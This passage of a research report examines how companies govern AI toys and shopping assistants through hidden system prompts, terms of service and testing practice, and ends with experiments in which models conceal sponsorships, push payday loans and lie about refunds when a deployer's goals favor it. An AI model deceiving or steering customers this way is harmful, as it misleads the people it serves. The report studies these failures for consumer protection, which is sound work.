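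These studies are not independent, because Lin, Neumann and Patsakis all drew on three of the same GitHub collections, which favor products that are popular with technical users or whose prompts are easy to extract. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) avoided leaks by gathering 57,500 prompts from public program code on GitHub, but a company selling a toy would be unlikely to leave its instructions there.

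### Whether prompts should stay secret

Companies have reasonable grounds to keep prompts confidential. Neumann and colleagues list protecting proprietary methods, defending against attacks, and keeping users from reading the safety rules and finding ways around them. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) point out that prompts often contain business logic and sensitive information, and they built a system to detect replies that leak prompts. A toy company might also worry that a competitor could quickly copy Clover the rabbit.

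Companies may already copy each other's instructions. Patsakis and colleagues found that the hidden instructions for Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants share up to 40% of their five-word sequences, though the text can't show whether one company influenced the other or both followed a common convention.

But companies do a poor job of keeping these instructions secret. Of the 62 companies that Patsakis and colleagues studied, 35 had written some defense against tampering or disclosure into their prompts, and most of those only told the model not to reveal its instructions. Nearly all the prompts in the collection had leaked or been reconstructed anyway. *Just Ask* (2026), which presents techniques for extracting prompts, concludes that current technology cannot keep them secret. Companies also sometimes expose prompts by accident. In September 2026, Schwartz reported in *Google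 Merchant Center Showing AI Prompts For Report* that Google's service for online sellers had displayed the AI's instructions in place of a summary of a shop's best products.

Determined competitors and attackers can therefore often get a prompt. Secrecy is more effective at keeping prompts from a parent choosing a toy, or a regulator who would rather not rely on leaks. It also goes against what users say they want. In a survey by Neumann and colleagues, 89% of respondents wanted at least some transparency.

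Lin and colleagues propose that independent reviewers read prompts in confidence. A toy company would show its instructions to an auditor, who would report on how they direct the toy to treat children, without publishing the text. This largely answers the objection about trade secrets and doesn't help children get around the rules. It would also be fairer than judging a company by a leaked prompt that may be out of date.

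The auditor would need the complete text that reaches the model. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude chatbot, but when Patsakis and colleagues compared five of them with leaked versions, the leaked texts were on average 6.6 times as long. Safety policy made up about 35% of the published text and 9% of the leaked text. Most of the extra material concerned tools, so Anthropic was not necessarily hiding anything harmful, but a reader of the published version would be misled about what the whole prompt contains. A deployer might also be unable to provide the complete text, because OpenAI can add messages that the deployer never sees.

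An auditor would also have to read a prompt more than once, because a company can change it within days. Neumann and colleagues traced the public edits to a Grok prompt during one week of July 2025. On July 9, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It added a similar one on July 12, and on July 15 it told the model to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

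## What product companies' terms and public policies promise and disclaim

Customers can't read most products' hidden instructions, but they can read the safety pages, age labels, privacy policies and terms of service that companies publish. The terms of service are the contract between a product's maker or seller and its customer, and they often disclaim what the company promises elsewhere. After suspending sales of its toys in late 2025, FoloToy announced that it was "firmly committed to building safe, age-appropriate AI companions". Under FoloToy's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force since November 20, 2025, the company "makes no guarantees regarding accuracy or appropriateness" of what its AI generates.

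The table compares FoloToy with six other organizations, including the toymakers Miko and Curio. Miko's promises come from its *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI*, and its conditions come from its *Privacy policy* (2026). Curio publishes a product summary that includes notes for language models. The clauses for the retailers, Walmart and Target, come mostly from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas captured Walmart's clauses in May 2026 (*Generative AI Output May Be Inaccurate*, 2026), but Walmart had issued a newer version by October, so the wording may have changed. Walmart's age rule comes from its older *Terms of Use* (2021). ConductAtlas (2026) first captured Target's clauses on shopping agents in March. The last two rows cover the *Terms & Conditions* of Oscar Stories, an app that generates bedtime stories, and a help page from the educational nonprofit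 Khan Academy. A dash marks a point outside the comparison.

| Company | What it promises or disclaims about the AI | Who has to check or answer for it | Age | Model | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy | No guarantee that replies are accurate or appropriate | The parent, even for replies that a child triggers | 18 to register or use; parents supervise children | Not named | Continued use counts as acceptance |
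| Miko | "No unsafe conversations" | The buyer, for using the robot lawfully | Made for 5 to 10; parental consent under 13 | Not named | Privacy policy changes at Miko's discretion; continued use counts as acceptance |
| Curio | "G-rated" content | — | 3 and up; one toy 7 and up | Not named | Software updates over the internet |
| Walmart | Output may be wrong, including prices | The customer, before buying | Legal age (2021 terms) | Unspecified third-party models | New version by October 2026 |
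| Target | No guarantee that a shopping agent acts as intended | The customer | — | Google's Gemini, according to press reports | Agent clauses added in March 2026 |
| Oscar Stories | Stories vary in accuracy and suitability | A supervising adult | Adults only for accounts; minors under supervision | — | — |
| Khan Academy | Replies may contain mistakes | The learner | Under 18 with an adult's guidance | — | — |

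### What the toymakers promise

Miko's safety page includes the question of whether children can get inappropriate responses. The company replies that its "multi-layer safety system is engineered specifically to prevent this", but doesn't say yes or no. It then lists four layers, from an age-filtered model to continuous safety testing, and gives all four the same description: "Blocks adult, violent, suggestive, or sensitive topics." The page may be unfinished, but a parent can't learn from it how the layers differ or whether a grandfather's death counts as a sensitive topic.

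A promise to block topics also doesn't cover conversations that are dangerous for other reasons. A Common Sense Media tester, using an account for an eight-year-old, asked the Miko 3 robot where to jump from besides a bunk bed, and its suggestions included a roof and a window. A topic filter may have missed this exchange because jumping isn't an adult, violent or suggestive topic.

Curio's term "G-rated" comes from the film industry, where raters watch a finished film before they label it. According to Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026), Curio's plush alien Grem is also supposed to offer little kids "endless conversation". That promise about behavior is worrying because the toy could keep children talking past bedtime.

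Parents can test some promises, such as the time limits Miko advertises among its parental controls. Miko also mentioned these limits when two US senators asked about safety. In a follow-up letter, Senator Blackburn's office (2026) pointed to PIRG's finding that parents could limit the companion phone app but not the robot itself. The senators also asked what testing kidSAFE, a certification program Miko had cited, did before certifying the robot. kidSAFE's *Official Membership Page* for another toy, Curio's Grok, reads like an advertisement, describing the toy as a "voice-powered buddy" for children aged 3 and up.

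### How FoloToy's terms make the parent responsible

FoloToy limits its responsibility partly by defining "Third-Party Content" to include anything a child submits and any output "influenced by prompts or configurations". It then declines responsibility for third-party content, "including Character outputs", and its characters include the ones it supplies itself. Every reply from a language model depends on a prompt, so on a literal reading, everything a FoloToy bear tells a child is third-party content.

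The terms also contradict themselves about children. Nobody under 18 may use the service, but a later clause covers what happens "if your child uses the Services". The parent agrees to supervise the child, ensure safe use, and take responsibility for the child's behavior and for replies influenced by what the child says. This makes some sense when owners write their own characters, since FoloToy can't know what they will write, but much less sense when a child talks to a character that FoloToy wrote.

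FoloToy prohibits customers from submitting 18 kinds of content, including obscenity, hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, but it gives no similar list of things the toy may not say. Walmart also prohibits shoppers from using its AI features to produce violent, abusive or deceptive content, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Harmful or Deceptive AI Use* (2026). Such rules help a company close an abusive customer's account, but customers can't learn from them what to expect from the AI.

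Companies' terms can also get in the way of people who test the products. FoloToy bans impersonating anyone and getting around its security measures, so a tester who poses as a six-year-old and asks a bear about sex might break several of its rules. Torney (2025), answering senators' questions for Common Sense Media, raised the same problem with the labs' rules. He warned that Google's ban on "misleading activities" could cover his organization's testers when they pose as children, and that a company could threaten legal action or close an account in the middle of an assessment. He would welcome explicit exceptions for good-faith testing.

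### From the lab's contract to the customer's

AI companies tend to make their customers responsible for output. OpenAI's usage policies require deployers to follow its rules on minors, and other AI suppliers' contracts require more. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, requires business customers in its *Master Services Agreement* to evaluate whether output suits their purpose, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Cognition disclaims all liability if a customer does not.

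Consumer companies use similar language to tell users to check AI output. ConductAtlas found that Walmart tells shoppers to "review and verify the Output before making any purchases", and that the finance company Mercury tells its users to evaluate output "for accuracy and appropriateness before use". Credit Karma tells its users to always verify its chatbots' answers.

The duty to check is reasonable for a software company that has engineers and a test suite, or for a shopper who can look at a product page. But someone who asks a chatbot about a loan may be asking because they can't judge the answer themselves. A toy speaks directly to the child, so a parent can review a reply only after the child has heard it, if at all.

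Common Sense Media's national poll suggests that many parents don't know what AI toys say to their children. Of those whose children use the toys, 4% reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% weren't sure whether it had. Even conscientious parents who rely on the toys' monitoring tools may not know what the toy said. In the group's tests, supposedly real-time alerts arrived late, and the transcripts available to parents were missing some words.

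### Who pays when a shopping agent makes a mistake

Retailers have started to write similar clauses for AI agents that can fill a cart and place an order for a customer. According to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*, Target's customers must give an agent explicit permission to use their account, which may include signing in and placing or returning orders. Target then treats what the agent buys as "transactions authorized by you". Customers must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything they consider unauthorized. According to ConductAtlas, they can withdraw the agent's access at any time.

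The press disagreed about whose agent this is. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* and TechSpot describe an assistant that Target itself is introducing, built on Google's Gemini. EMARKETER describes third-party agents and a planned Gemini integration. EMARKETER's account fits the clause better, because Target asks customers to notify "the Agentic Commerce Agent and Target", as if they were separate parties. It also makes the clause easier to defend, since a store has limited control over software that someone else runs. But Target chose to connect Gemini to its store, and customers have even less control than Target over how Gemini interprets a request for "the usual detergent".

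Futurism warns that shoppers will pay if the agent picks a far more expensive version of the right item. They may be able to send it back, since agents can return orders. Target's clause matters more when the item is perishable or nobody notices the order in time to return it.

There is no settled practice for such cases, and customers aren't part of the negotiations over who is liable. Courtney Robinson of Akoya, which moves financial data between banks and apps, told Fortune (*AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, 2026) that liability is "wide open right now and being negotiated company to company".

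### When a disclaimer holds

Consumer law in most countries lets a company warn that its service makes mistakes and limit, to some extent, its liability to adults who accepted clear terms. Courts are less willing to enforce a term that the customer had no real chance to notice, that contradicts what the company advertised, or that excludes liability for physical injury. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. US law varies by state and generally lets companies disclaim more.

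Walmart's clause on prices is probably fairly defensible. Under the clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a price given by the AI "does not constitute an offer to sell". If the assistant quotes $40 for a $60 blender, the shopper sees the real price at checkout and can walk away. But a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may already have spent money relying on it, as happened in the Air Canada case.

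FoloToy's terms are harder to assess because Singapore law governs them and the company excludes liability for indirect and consequential damages only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", which leaves the extent of the exclusion open. A parent's signature may also do little to limit a claim that belongs to the child, who did not agree to the terms. And if a company advertises safe conversations, a disclaimer further down may not protect it from a claim of misleading advertising.

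Companies can't remove some customer rights by contract. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), an analysis of how AI agents' terms interact with existing law, discusses one such right in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted. Customers can reverse an automated transaction made in error if the system gave them no chance to correct it, even if the contract makes them responsible for every mistake.

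The rule would not protect every Target customer. Someone who had the chance to correct an order and didn't has arguably accepted it, so a confirmation screen might defeat the claim. The Act also refers to an error that a person makes in dealing with someone else's software, so it is less clear whether the rule covers an error by the shopper's own agent.

Few customers will find out whether these terms are enforceable. FoloToy and Walmart both require individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute and customers can't join in a class action, and hardly anyone would go through that over a purchase as small as a box of detergent.

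### Age labels as policy

An age label restricts who may talk to the AI, and a company can use it in place of rules about what the AI may say. If a toy is labeled 13+, the company can present a mature reply as suitable for the intended user. That argument is much weaker if the company's ads show much younger children, as Common Sense Media found with some cuddly toys. Parents then get conflicting messages about who the toy is for, and they are probably persuaded more by the photos in the ads than by the label.

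FoloToy's age limit is stranger because, taken literally, it would exclude every child from a service for talking toys. The company may only mean that an adult has to hold the account. The terms for Oscar Stories, a bedtime story app, say this much more clearly: only adults can hold accounts and make purchases, but minors can use the service under supervision. A parent still has to hear a story to know whether it suits the child.

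The age of 13 recurs because US children's privacy law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from anyone younger. In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) barred developers from sending it any personal information about children under 13. OpenAI has since replaced those terms, but they show that an age limit can begin as a rule about data. Such a limit doesn't show that anyone has established what a 12- or 13-year-old can safely hear from a toy.

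### Mattel and OpenAI

Mattel, the maker of Barbie and Hot Wheels, has been far more cautious about this limit than many small toymakers. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI and expected to present a first product later that year. Fortune's *Mattel taps OpenAI to help it design toys, other products* (2025) mentioned digital assistants based on Mattel characters and more interactive versions of Uno and the Magic 8 Ball as possible results.

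Mattel's collaboration with OpenAI had not produced a product by December, when the company told Axios that it had nothing planned for the holiday season (*Mattel's collaboration with OpenAI won't emerge this year*, 2025). Mattel added that its first product would be for "older customers and families" because OpenAI's developer interface supports only those aged 13 and over. This is a stricter reading than OpenAI's usage policies require. Mattel has a strong reason to choose the safer interpretation because it has a famous brand to protect, while a seller that can reopen under another name has less to lose.

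"Families" usually include small children. Senator Stephen Padilla, who had proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots, asked Mattel and OpenAI in January whether by "families" they meant that children and adults would use the products together (California State Senate, 2026). He also asked whether any of the products would act as friends or companions, and whether regulators would see the first one before it went on sale.

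Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) urged Mattel to make the delay permanent. Branch (2025), in *Dangers posed by AI-powered toys*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, pointed out that FoloToy's bear had used the same family of models that Mattel planned to use. This is a reason to ask Mattel about its safeguards, but weak evidence of how Mattel's toys would behave, since they could have a different system prompt and better filters.

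As of June 2026, Mattel had still not unveiled a product, according to Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026). Its rival Hasbro had begun licensing AI versions of 11 characters to other businesses, for uses such as greeting people in stores. Hasbro isn't aiming these characters at children under 13 and is still considering how to bring AI toys to that age group, but a Mr. Potato Head that greets shoppers will meet many young children anyway.

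### App store rules

App makers have to accept Apple's and Google's conditions to reach most phones. Since early 2024, Google's Play store has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Apple revised its age ratings in 2025, replacing 12+ and 17+ with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and told developers to account for chatbot features when answering the questions that determine an app's rating. The rating therefore depends heavily on how well the developer predicts what the chatbot will say and how candidly the developer reports it.

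The app stores take on little of the responsibility. Under Oscar Stories' terms, Google is not responsible for the app's content but may enforce the terms directly against the user. A parent whose child hears a frightening story would therefore have to complain to the app maker rather than to Google.

These rules also cover only part of a talking toy. Apple or Google can review the companion app that a parent installs, but the toy may send conversations directly to the toy company's server.

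### Unnamed models and changing rules

None of the three toymakers names its AI model in the documents compared here. Miko promises parents transparency "with nothing hidden", yet the senators still had to ask which models its products use in their follow-up letter of February 2026. By contrast, the robot maker Ozobot tells users that its app connects to services including OpenAI and Google Gemini, and links to both companies' privacy policies. Ozobot also disclaims control over how they handle data, but its disclosure at least lets a teacher look up the labs' own rules.

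A company can also change its supplier, its instructions or its filters after the sale. Toymakers' notice clauses mostly cover changes to documents. Bondu promises in its *Privacy Policy* to give 30 days' notice before a change to that policy takes effect, and Miko promises to announce material changes as the law requires. Neither promise covers changes to the toy's answers, such as what it says about death.

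Remote changes can protect children who already own a toy. In 2025, FoloToy used its cloud system to deploy stricter safety rules, which was much faster than recalling its bears. The same system would let a company loosen the rules just as quickly, without changing its terms.

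## What surveys and interviews show about how product teams write the rules

Researchers do not appear to have studied product teams at small importers or at toy companies like FoloToy, which tightened its bears' rules remotely. Only a small share of participants in broader studies work in retail. The closest evidence comes from people who build other products on AI models, and it covers how they test and whom they hold responsible in more detail than how they decide on a particular rule.

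### Who product managers think is responsible

A product manager sets a team's priorities and, at least officially, decides when a product is ready for customers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the tech industry. They also surveyed 303 people who work in product management, mostly in the US and the UK. About half of the respondents were product managers, and the rest had jobs such as product marketing or design. About 12% worked in retail and 16% in manufacturing, but the published results don't show these groups' answers separately.

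In the survey, 77% said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Anyone who used a chatbot for office work could take part, so this figure may include people outside product teams. Respondents could tick several difficulties, and 27% ticked "none", so at least 4% gave contradictory answers by ticking both "none" and a lack of clarity.

When asked what they had done about responsible use, 47% of respondents said they had taken steps to protect private data, 38% had asked about the limitations of a model or its data, and 25% had audited an AI tool. 20% had taken none of the listed steps. Only 14% had tried adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI misbehave. A toy company would need such testing to learn whether its toy rabbit will explain how to light a match. The share is probably higher among teams that sell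 AI products, since someone who only uses AI to summarize meetings has little reason to test it this way.

The interviews help explain why people do so little. One manager, whom the researchers call Peter, said he trusted his colleagues to have approved a product because so many teams review it before launch. Another, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so a manager who holds up a launch over a vague worry may miss out on them.

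In earlier studies, engineers and designers thought it was the product manager's job to settle ethical questions. Smith and colleagues found that product managers tended to think this was their superiors' job, and that their own was to follow standards others had set. In a large company, everyone could therefore assume that someone else had approved the rabbit's sad goodbye. A three-person toy company can't assume that another team has checked it, but it may have nobody who knows what to check.

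Support from the top seems to matter. The odds that a respondent reported adversarial testing were about 14 times as high where the employer had a policy on generative AI. The paper describes this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, but a ratio of odds overstates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of respondents whose employer had no policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean just over 40% of those whose employer had one, or between eight and nine times the share. The survey also doesn't show that the policy caused the testing. A company that already takes the risks seriously may well both write a policy and hire testers, and a toymaker that only copied the policy might get no testing.

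These are people's own accounts of their work, and the interviewees were volunteers. A large Californian technology company circulated the invitation, and some participants recommended others. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people already interested in responsible AI, so typical teams may do less. Google funded the research.

Regulators can demand answers from companies that would not agree to an interview. In October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent formal notices to four providers of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. eSafety found that two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. Peter, who assumed that a specialist colleague had checked the product, would have been wrong at either company. Four companies are not a representative sample, and eSafety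 may have chosen them because it was already worried about them.

### How teams write and test prompts

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the daily work. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people for 45 to 60 minutes each. Most built products on models rented from a lab. The group included designers, engineers, data scientists, researchers and two marketing professionals. One interviewee worked on AI for a large retailer or its suppliers, and another on a platform that generates educational material, but nobody made toys.

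Twelve of the 19 said they started with "vibe checks", which means trying the product and judging whether the replies feel right. A designer of a creative writing assistant, at an organization of fewer than five people, made this a routine. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and asked herself whether each reply would sound like a real person if she said it aloud. She then scored each reply out of ten in a large spreadsheet to help her see which prompt worked best.

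A small toy company could plausibly write its rabbit's prompt the same way. The method suits a character's voice, which has no standard test. It is much worse at finding rare, dangerous replies. If the rabbit gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, a designer who tries 100 has about a one in ten chance of seeing it.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that product teams need vibe checks because a language model's replies vary and often have no single correct version. Participants found the standard benchmarks for models "bordering on useless" for their products. The argument is convincing for tone and humor, but a team can count some failures directly, such as a toy telling a child where to find knives.

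Most teams also consulted users or experts. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and 15 worked with experts. The participant from retail AI had interior designers score the accuracy of his product's output, and a team working on legal research had lawyers check its answers. A child psychologist would be the obvious expert for a toy, but no study shows how often toymakers consult one. Useful feedback is also harder to get from young children, who may enjoy replies that would alarm their parents.

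Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble using test results to improve their products. One team gave its training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team hadn't noticed this and accepted that it had to do something, but it couldn't tell from her reaction whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Similarly, if parents complained that the rabbit seemed clingy, a toy company would have trouble telling whether the cause was a line in the prompt, the model's default behavior or the notes the server keeps about the child.

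Teams may also lack a shared definition of a failing result. One participant asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly, and nobody answered.

Teams with larger budgets have these problems too. Van der Maden and colleagues summarize an earlier study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing. Only 36.3% had proper mechanisms for evaluating their products.

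Labs can involve outsiders for much longer. For *PolicyPad* (2025), researchers working with OpenAI spent 15 weeks observing experts draft rules for model behavior. No comparable study of a deployer exists, so it is unclear whether any consumer company gives its prompt that much attention.

### Deadlines, engagement targets and lawyers

The evidence on deadlines is fairly consistent. One participant told van der Maden and colleagues that when test results arrive late, the response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later". He added that nobody then invests in fixing the known faults. Another said that some teams launch without evaluating the product at all. Together with Jae's remark about promotion, this suggests that a rule about bedtime or secrets is most likely to be adopted if someone raises it before it can delay a launch.

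The influence of engagement targets on the rules is harder to trace. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that employees look at their performance targets and see "growth, growth, growth and speed, speed, speed", so a team could plausibly keep a farewell that prolongs play. But neither study traced a target to the wording of a prompt, and the leaked companion prompt that forbids ending a conversation doesn't show why its author wrote that line.

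Researchers know even less about legal review. One of van der Maden's participants cited compliance with the European Union's AI Act as a reason for testing. A manager in the other study described an internal tool that records where a product's data came from and under what license, so that compliance staff can check it later. Lawyers may well add refusals and disclaimers to prompts, as they do to terms of service, but researchers have not documented this practice.

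Other recent studies cover related topics but don't answer these questions. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws partly on hour-long interviews, conducted in Korean, with five people who build products such as banking chatbots and call-center tools. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15, but they asked how managers use AI in their own work, not what rules they set for customers.

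In the Microsoft study, researchers compared how often people said they used AI with records of their actual use, with respondents' consent. A study of deployers could similarly compare what a team says about its rules with the saved versions of its system prompt. The version history from the week before launch might show who removed a safety rule and what replaced it.

### What parents want from AI toys

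The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 US parents of children aged 0 to 8 for Common Sense Media between December 1 and 8, 2025. It ran the survey online in English and Spanish and weighted the results to make them nationally representative.

Common Sense Media has published two figures for the share of parents who want an AI toy to be a companion. Its risk assessment of AI toys gives 22%. *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026), the full report on the poll, gives 19%, which Common Sense Media (2026) announced as "nearly one in five". The 19% figure is safer to use because it comes from the full report. Both documents report that 56% of parents do not want a companion, which leaves roughly a quarter with no clear view.

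Parents whose children already use AI toys are more open to companionship from them. Among parents whose children use one daily, 48% were at least somewhat interested in companionship, compared with 23% where children use one weekly or less and 12% where they don't use one. Parents who want a companion may be more likely to buy such a toy, or they may get used to the idea once the toy is in the house. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Slightly more than half of the daily users' parents expressed no interest in companionship, the feature that toymakers advertise most warmly.

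Learning matters much more to them, and 70% say it is extremely or very important that a toy help their child learn. A parent may therefore buy the rabbit for its counting games, but because it also acts as a best friend, sales figures would count the purchase as demand for a companion.

On data, 42% of parents wanted the toy to save nothing. Another 27% were comfortable with saved data if they could view or delete it, and 19% only if it stayed on the device. A toy that saves nothing can't refer back to last week's conversation, which many parents would accept, but its maker also can't show them a transcript of what it said, which they might want. The company could leave storage off until a parent turns it on, which would respect the largest group's preference and still let other parents check on the toy.

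Parents' purchases can differ from their stated fears. Robb and Mann found that 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one, even though 83% of all parents were at least moderately concerned about the collection of personal information. In Britain, The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reported similar findings from a British Standards Institution poll. That poll counted any "AI-enabled toy or device", which may include much more than talking toys. In Robb and Mann's US poll, only 12% of parents of children under 5 and 19% of parents of children aged 5 to 8 owned an AI toy.

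Parents who buy a toy despite these worries may expect the maker to have dealt with the dangers. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) reports interviews with ten parents about AI that joins in a child's make-believe. Seven would use it only with robust guardrails. Parents also preferred the AI to stay within the story the child had chosen. Even with guardrails, they did not fully trust the AI and felt they had to take an active part in keeping the child safe.

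A poll question about "companions" is also too general to settle how a toy should talk. Parents might reject the word but like a rabbit that asks how nursery went, or accept it and be appalled when the rabbit sulks at bedtime. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions, and asked them where safe conversation ends and harm begins. A toy company could test its own prompt this way before launch, using a few dozen of the rabbit's replies.

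### What users want to know about system prompts

The AISPA auditors support their case for openness with a survey by Neumann and colleagues, in which nearly 90% of 109 English-speaking users wanted some transparency about system prompts. The researchers first explained system prompts with real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then asked about benefits, risks, disclosure and control.

The headline figure combines the roughly 68% who definitely wanted transparency with the 21% who said it depended on the situation, for instance on whether the AI was giving medical or financial advice. Participants didn't always want to read everything. When they chose what to see at different moments, the complete prompt accounted for 27% of choices and a summary of it for 23%. Most participants (73%) also accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing prompts.

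About 79% of participants also wanted to influence the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction. Others preferred to set preferences or choose among ready-made options. For a toy, this might mean a setting that lets parents choose whether the rabbit responds to questions about death with a religious answer, a plain one or a suggestion that the child ask them.

People were least comfortable with instructions about the AI's role and identity and most comfortable with those about safety and compliance, though their average ratings for both were on the comfortable side of the scale. Role and identity take up a larger share of single-purpose prompts than of general ones, so a larger share of a talking toy's prompt may be about the subject that users were least comfortable with.

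The survey is small, and 44% of its participants used AI at least daily, so it may not represent people who use AI only through a store's chat window or a child's toy. Participants also gave up nothing by asking for transparency. Neumann and colleagues did not test whether people would open a disclosure page, and they cite research showing that most users never change default settings. A published prompt could still be useful if few customers read it, because a journalist or a consumer group could read it for them.

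About 60% of participants wanted the information when they first used a product, and 55% wanted it when the system was updated. Bondu has promised notice of changes to its privacy policy, but parents would not learn from that notice that the toy's instructions had changed.

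## Experiments on how far a company's instructions change a model

How much a product's hidden instructions matter depends on how closely the model follows them. Researchers have measured this by giving many models instructions like those a company might write and counting how many replies comply. In most of these tests, the instruction favors the company over the customer.

### Favoring a sponsored product

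In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favor airlines that paid the company a commission. The model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The prompt did not require models to favor sponsors, so those that recommended the cheap flight were not disobeying, and a direct order might well produce higher rates.

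In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and left out the price in 21%. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price but concealed the sponsorship about 98% of the time.

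Wu and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this would benefit the user. A user in financial trouble then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two of the original OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with a range from 17% to 81%. They promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search, which would also count a warning against such loans as promotion. The researchers read 30 replies and put the error below 2%, but even finding no mistakes in 30 replies would be consistent with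 an error rate of nearly 10%. With that much error, the true rate of promotion would still be very high.

When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. Asking for one helps shoppers who already suspect the assistant, but probably few others.

Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that wants to protect its customers therefore has to test its instructions on the model it uses.

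The tests described above measured what models wrote, but not what people bought. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book through either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
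|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference to the rate, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The labels had no statistically significant effect on the rate. All five models were about equally persuasive, and they often played down the other books with caveats and flat descriptions. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, fewer than 15% of participants reported noticing any bias.

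The experiment doesn't show that shoppers ended up worse off. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were no worse than the others, and participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes more generally that a model's choice of product doesn't measure the buyer's benefit. But when Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade.

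### Denying a refund

Whether a model tells a customer the truth about a refund they are owed is more clear-cut than whether it favors a sponsor, which can be a matter of emphasis. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which 18 models act as customer service agents in eight areas, including shop refunds, airline refunds and subscription cancellations.

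A false statement may come from ignorance, so the researchers first gave each model the company's policy and the customer's record and asked what the customer was owed. They scored a conversation only if the model had answered correctly. In one version, the model then received a business goal that favored denying the claim, with no mention of lying. In another, it received an explicit order to deny the claim and give a false explanation. Another AI model played the customer, with three levels of trust in the model being tested. The table gives the range across the three trust levels for half of the models.

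| Model | Lied when given only a business goal | Lied when ordered to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 9–14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 13–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3–5% | 83–84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

Thirteen of the 18 models lied in more than 80% of conversations when ordered to. On average, the 18 models lied in about 69% of conversations with the order and 24–25% with only the business goal. The order may not account for the whole difference, because that version of the prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples.

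For ordinary companies, an instruction that sets a business goal is more worrying than an instruction to lie, because many retailers might tell an assistant to keep refund costs down but few would tell it to lie about refunds. Given an instruction of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about half the time. A company's choice of model can therefore determine whether its assistant tells customers the truth, even if nobody on the product team intended to deceive them.

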